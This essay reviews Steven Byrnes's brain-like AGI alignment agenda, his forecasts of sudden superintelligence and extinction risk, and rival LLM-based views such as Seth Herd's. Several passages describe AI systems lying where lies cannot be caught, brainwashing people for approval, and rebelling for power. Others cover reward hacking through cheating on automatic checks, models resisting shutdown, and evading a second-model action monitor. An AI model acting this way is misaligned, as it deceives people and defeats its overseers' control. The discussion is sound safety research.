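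Byrnes would leave out the two rewards for enemies by fixing the innate setting so that everyone counts as a friend. An AGI doesn't need spite to stop a bully, since sympathy for the victim is enough. However, it may need at least a trace of an emotion to recognise that emotion in others.

Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because an AGI that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AGI proud of respecting what people want. But an AGI that wanted both to increase pleasure and to win approval might slowly change social norms until people accepted the drips. He replies that an AGI with foresight could notice the drift and object to it. He also argues that a very strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and a very weak one would do nothing, so some setting in between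 should work. That doesn't follow, since the AGI might switch abruptly from one extreme to the other as the strength increases, and Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't conclusive.

Byrnes spent longer on whether Approval Reward would still work under a great imbalance of power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, and human decency may depend on living among people who can catch wrongdoing. A superintelligence could find lies that had no realistic chance of being discovered. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it.

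Byrnes answers that approval can matter to people even when they have no way of obtaining it. Some people, for example, try to live up to a cartoon character, who doesn't exist and so can't be brainwashed into approving of them. Byrnes also notices that he worries about lying to people who wouldn't mind, yet is happy to annoy someone by disagreeing in public if he is sure he is right. He concludes that his motive is pride in being honest, and that this kind of pride can withstand extreme differences in power if it develops in the right way. The evidence is thin because it is largely his own introspection, and he has never had that kind of power.

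Byrnes describes two ways an AGI could come to take pride in being honest rather than in seeming honest, using the example of a man called Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may take up wine because people he admires think it is impressive. Or he may love the taste, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then want to be the sort of person they would admire. Byrnes distrusts the first route for AGI. An AGI that wants a particular person's approval will probably learn to come across well before it learns to be good, because how it comes across is what predicts that person's reaction.

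Byrnes prefers to start from a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. By the second route, these might develop into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty himself, and he admits familiarity may be part of the appeal. He is still unsure how the mechanism works, and in particular whether it relies on a false belief that other people share one's tastes, which a smart AGI would soon correct.

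The result would be what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would study how to protect the world from a rogue superintelligence and tell people their options, even unwelcome ones. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the others less. An AGI that acted on its own conclusions could do more, but any flaw in its values would shape the whole future. An AGI that was simply a helpful assistant would tend to tell people what they wanted to hear. The honest adviser's weakness is that people might not believe it.

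A commenter suggested making AGIs risk-averse instead, so that they would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on seizing power. In Byrnes's reply, a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and honest advice has a probability X of saving the world. If either fails, a rogue superintelligence destroys everyone, including the AGI. A successful rebellion is worth at least as much to the AGI as successful advice, so honest advice is the worse choice unless X is above 50 per cent, however risk-averse the AGI is. Bad advice that pleases the humans, meanwhile, is certain to earn the payment. The commenter replied that the training method was cheap enough for every developer to adopt, which would remove the threat of a rogue superintelligence. Universal adoption would answer Byrnes's objection, but his scenario makes that much cooperation unlikely.

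At the end of the July post, Byrnes chose personality as his next subject. Some people are motivated by the truth and others by telling people what they want to hear. He thinks much of this difference comes from genes that make innate drives stronger or weaker. If he could work out how the strength of a drive affects an adult's character, programmers would have a better idea of how to set the same drives in an AGI.

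Byrnes's latest annual review, *My AGI safety research* (2026), appeared on 4 December. He copied its description of the threat from the previous year's review with minor updates, and it is still the one he had as a hobbyist in 2019. Above it he placed a joke adapted from the television comedy *The Good Place*, in which a character hopes for an intervention on AI risk that is sure to do good, instead of a mythical animal.

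## The agenda among other alignment research programs

Most people who work on AI alignment study LLMs, and Byrnes's agenda is small by comparison. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, sorts the field by topic and loosely estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting the outputs of LLMs, mainly at the companies that build them. It lists Byrnes as one of nine researchers trying to make RL agents safe even when the programmers get the reward wrong. That entry fits his recent work on reward functions better than his neuroscience, but the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic.

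### What each side expects

According to the reviewers, people who adjust LLMs tend to assume that these models might develop into AGI, that progress will be fairly smooth, and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Byrnes instead expects AGI to come from another kind of algorithm, to arrive suddenly, and to be much easier to build than to align.

The two sides also have different evidence. LLM researchers can run experiments on the models they worry about. Some found, for example, that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it deceive people and resist shutdown, though nobody trained it to do either. Byrnes has to reason from brains, simpler RL programs and theory. The experiments are much better evidence, but he thinks the models they test differ from the dangerous kind in the most important way.

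Byrnes set out the disagreement in June 2025 in two posts, one on "foom" and one on "doom". Foom is a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would figure things out far better and faster than people do in nearly every field. Doom is human extinction, which he expects to follow unless someone makes a technical breakthrough first. He guessed that more than 95 per cent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance thought LLMs were on a continuous path to superintelligence.

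Many of those people also fear extinction. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes caricatures them as putting its probability at 5 to 50 per cent but not expecting AI to be ruthless by default. His own estimate is higher, and in the 2025 posts he called probabilities of 50 per cent or less bafflingly over-optimistic.

### An algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes bases his argument for a more powerful algorithm on the human brain. Its design fits in a small genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what each layer of the cortex does, and the simulations based on them are toy models. A complete and correct theory would let programmers build something with human abilities. Byrnes concludes that at least one very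 powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

An obvious objection is that AI companies spend billions of dollars on research and would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is so much money to be made, but he lists a few simple ideas that arrived surprisingly late, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which was still unproved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that the proof could still be simple, since many proofs look elegant once someone has found them.

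A better reply is that LLMs already have much of what the cortex has. One commenter quoted Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several rival designs perform about as well as the transformer, the network behind most LLMs, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Another commenter made the fair point that the designs might share a limit because they share a general approach.

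A third commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, thought the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same kind of thing. If so, LLMs may mainly lack the structures beneath the cortex, and AGI could be an LLM with some parts added. This seems the most serious objection, because human achievements show that the whole brain works but not which part of it LLMs are missing.

Byrnes also debated at length whether the algorithm would be enough. A commenter pointed out that a human brain needs years of teaching by adults and that nobody has heard of a brilliant feral child. In reply, Byrnes cited Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created with a grammar no adult had taught them. He thinks a suitable training environment would be easy to provide, and that simulated blocks to stack and free access to the internet, especially YouTube, would probably do. The sign language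 is good evidence that children can go beyond what they observe, but the deaf children invented it together, in a human society.

### Fast, and on little computing power

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train and run an AGI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. Once this kind of AI does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, he expects it to need between 0 and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, puts the corresponding figure for LLMs in the millions. Byrnes expects the transition to take at most two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

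Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman then takes very little. An LLM gets much of its human-level knowledge early by copying text, whereas a brain-like AGI would have to work everything out. It would therefore be useless for most purposes until it was nearly as capable as a person. Its developers could then give it more neurons, speed it up and run many copies that share what they learn.

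Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has long argued that takeoff will be more gradual. Someone reasoning like him might reply that developers will make AI larger and faster and run more copies of it before it reaches human level, to make up for its weaknesses, so those advantages will already be used up when it gets there. Byrnes answers that progress can be gradual only if something holds it back, and he can't think what that would be. But his failure to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially for an algorithm that nobody has seen.

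It is also uncertain whether the graphics card would have enough memory. One commenter started from an estimate of 100 trillion synapses in the human brain. At one byte each, they would need 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. The commenter admitted that treating a synapse as one number in a neural network is very rough.

Byrnes's argument may hold even if the figure is higher. Another commenter, who expected a slower takeoff than Byrnes does, estimated that a brain's lifetime of computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Even at $200,000, thousands of groups could afford to train a brain-like AGI once they knew how. Governments that watched only the largest data centres would miss most of these groups.

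This is why Byrnes wants to solve alignment before brain-like AI looks useful. He doesn't expect much help from the new AI, since inventing superintelligence would be easier for any system good enough to do alignment research. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs will help people trying to replace them. Almost everyone he can think of who does that work presents it as good for safety, and McCaleb's claim that biological designs may be easier to align is an example from Byrnes's own institute. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group opposes more capable AI of any kind.

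In 2025 Byrnes tentatively gave his timeline as "probably 5 to 25 years". A commenter asked why anyone who had given up on LLMs should expect a breakthrough so soon, when neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's algorithm for so long. Part of the answer is that computing is now cheap enough for many more people to experiment at the scale of a brain.

### Why good behaviour might not carry over

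Byrnes accepts that the LLMs of mid-2025 were generally nice and probably weren't hiding ruthless plans. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) attributes this to how they learn. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an LLM that sees that the next letter in a text is "a" becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context. What it observes turns directly into what it does. People don't learn this way. Watching someone else's arm move doesn't move your own. You might take up skateboarding because someone you admire does it, but if someone you despise takes it up, you may well lose interest.

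Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would see people as someone with no social instincts would, unless its reward function gave it something like those instincts. Someone without them who saw Ahmed queueing for ice cream would learn that people who queue get ice cream, and perhaps something about what Ahmed wants. They might join the queue if they wanted ice cream too, but they would have no reason to care whether Ahmed got any.

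Byrnes illustrates how much of LLMs' ability comes from imitation with the example of a difficult mathematical proof, using numbers he admits are invented. An untrained model has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of writing the proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, and RL then raises it to 30 per cent. Because pretraining makes the proof 10⁴⁷ times more likely and RL makes it only another 300 times more likely, Byrnes gives imitation nearly all the credit. But someone who needs the proof might give more credit to RL, because it turns a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds.

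Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: lasting kindness, kindness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as grumpiness or incoherence. People write mostly about lasting kindness, so the model mostly learns that kind. Training on human ratings then removes much of the grumpiness, but raters can't tell the two kinds of kindness apart, so their ratio stays the same. A newer method rewards the model for passing automatic checks, such as tests of computer code, which favours whatever works, including cheating. Byrnes expects this to increase the share of betrayal. As evidence, he cites heavy users' reports that models trained this way lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

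The best answer to this argument is that developers could keep the imitation by adding a better learning algorithm to an LLM instead of starting from scratch. The new system might then inherit the LLM's decency. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) cites the properties of LLMs as the main reason for growing more optimistic over the past five years, but estimates that the work is only 10 to 20 per cent done and not on track to finish in time. Byrnes replies that an LLM could reach superintelligence only through much more selection for competence, which would leave less of the human influence. Nobody knows how much would remain, and a system built from scratch would have none.

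### LLMs in 2026

Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that LLMs would never reach superintelligence, whatever data, training or tools their developers added. He thought imitation limited them to existing human knowledge. A commenter who worked a lot with mathematics complained that o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, produced a false proof at least 95 per cent of the time when asked for anything nontrivial.

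Seventeen months later, AI had produced a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it among several AI-assisted results from the same ten days in November. No person had found a proof, so no model could have copied one. At least in mathematics, the ceiling Byrnes described doesn't exist. Another commenter had suggested in 2025 that LLMs might get past it with proof-checking software, which can reward a correct answer that nobody knows in advance.

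The proof also weakens his prediction that LLMs would remain research aids like Google or a programmer's text editor. VentureBeat notes that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies, so LLMs may not yet be independent researchers, but proving a famous conjecture is beyond what a search engine can do. LLM agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little, which is a reason to be wary of anyone's list of things LLMs will never do.

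In June 2026, five months before the proof, Byrnes added a note to an earlier post saying that he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines keep getting better but aren't going to take over the world. He meant that LLMs might keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter more. Almost no achievement by an LLM could refute this version of his claim unless he says in advance what those other things are.

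Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who promise to reconsider when AI does some dramatic thing, then pick a new thing once it has. The complaint applies less easily to Byrnes because he named a test in 2025. He wanted to see an AI write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. No AI is known to have done this, but even an excellent founder needs years to build such a company, so the lack of one in 2026 is weak evidence of what today's models could do. The test is also far above what most people can manage, as a commenter noted, since nearly everyone has a boss who assigns their tasks and keeps the project on course.

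On 4 December 2026, two weeks after the proof, Byrnes still described the brain's algorithm as more powerful than LLMs. The proof doesn't refute that, and it doesn't affect whether such an algorithm could run on cheap hardware or would be ruthless by default. But it makes his scenario as a whole less likely, because he expected superintelligence to arrive in a world much like 2025's, and LLMs may change the world first or find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes has said he isn't sure he would care if LLMs found it, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

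The events of 2026 may also strengthen one of his warnings. He trusted LLMs because he thought their abilities came mostly from imitation, and he wrote in 2025 that people should worry more about scheming if RL became more important. If RL is what took the models beyond human knowledge, he underestimated what they could do and has more reason to worry about scheming.

### The reasons he keeps to himself

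One reason Byrnes gives for doubting LLMs, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, is that they have no equivalent of the way people keep learning over long periods, alone and in groups. An LLM can take notes while it works, but its network normally stays the same between rounds of training. He believes no change to that training could turn it into real continual learning.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also thinks today's models lack something important. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he rejects the excuse that businesses are slow to adopt new technology, citing Byrnes's point that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy quickly. AI companies are more hopeful. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted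 a satisfying solution in 2026.

Byrnes mostly avoids arguing about what LLMs lack, partly because he fears giving someone a useful idea. He has also explained that he would rather not correct people who are racing to build superintelligence with the wrong method. He doesn't want to talk others out of preparing for dangerous LLMs either, because he thinks that work is worthwhile.

This makes sense if he is right, but it gives everyone else a prediction with only part of the argument for it. Readers can't check reasons they haven't seen, so they must judge him largely by his record, which the Riemann proof has damaged. His confidence is also hard to gauge. In the 2025 post he ruled out LLMs forever, then added that he could be wrong. Elsewhere he has contrasted himself with more confident sceptics, including Astera's Dileep George, and said that his own view comes with a shrug.

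### Seth Herd's alternative

Seth Herd, a coworker of Byrnes's at Astera, also uses neuroscience to predict what dangerous AI will be like, but he expects it to grow out of LLMs. He spent 23 years in the laboratory of Randall O'Reilly, who shares Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch. Herd thinks LLMs already resemble the brain's language areas and mainly need lasting memory, better awareness of their own mistakes, and the ability to manage long plans to become capable of taking over. He gives a 50 to 90 per cent probability that the first AI capable of a takeover will be an LLM with such additions.

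Parts of Herd's forecast can already be checked. Coding agents now keep notes and to-do lists, which are crude versions of the memory and planning he has in mind. He admits he was wrong in 2023 about how soon such additions would become useful. He expects developers to align these systems much as they do now, with a few extra safeguards, such as having a second copy of the model review each action before the agent takes it. He thinks a clever enough model could probably get around this review, but that the review might help while AI is only slightly superhuman. He also hopes LLMs will learn badly before they learn well, so that people see the danger coming.

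Like Byrnes, Herd used to keep some of his ideas about the brain private in case they sped up AGI. He now thinks they wouldn't speed it up, because LLMs have overtaken brain-like approaches. But he doesn't dismiss Byrnes's scenario, and says it could come first if LLMs turn out to have limits that would otherwise be welcome.

Byrnes wants people to keep preparing for dangerous LLMs. He isn't confident enough in his own forecast to recruit from a community he already considers pathetically small, and he would like researchers to plan for more than one kind of AI. Herd's estimate also supports this, because it leaves a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the first AI capable of a takeover will be something other than an augmented LLM, and very few people are preparing for that.
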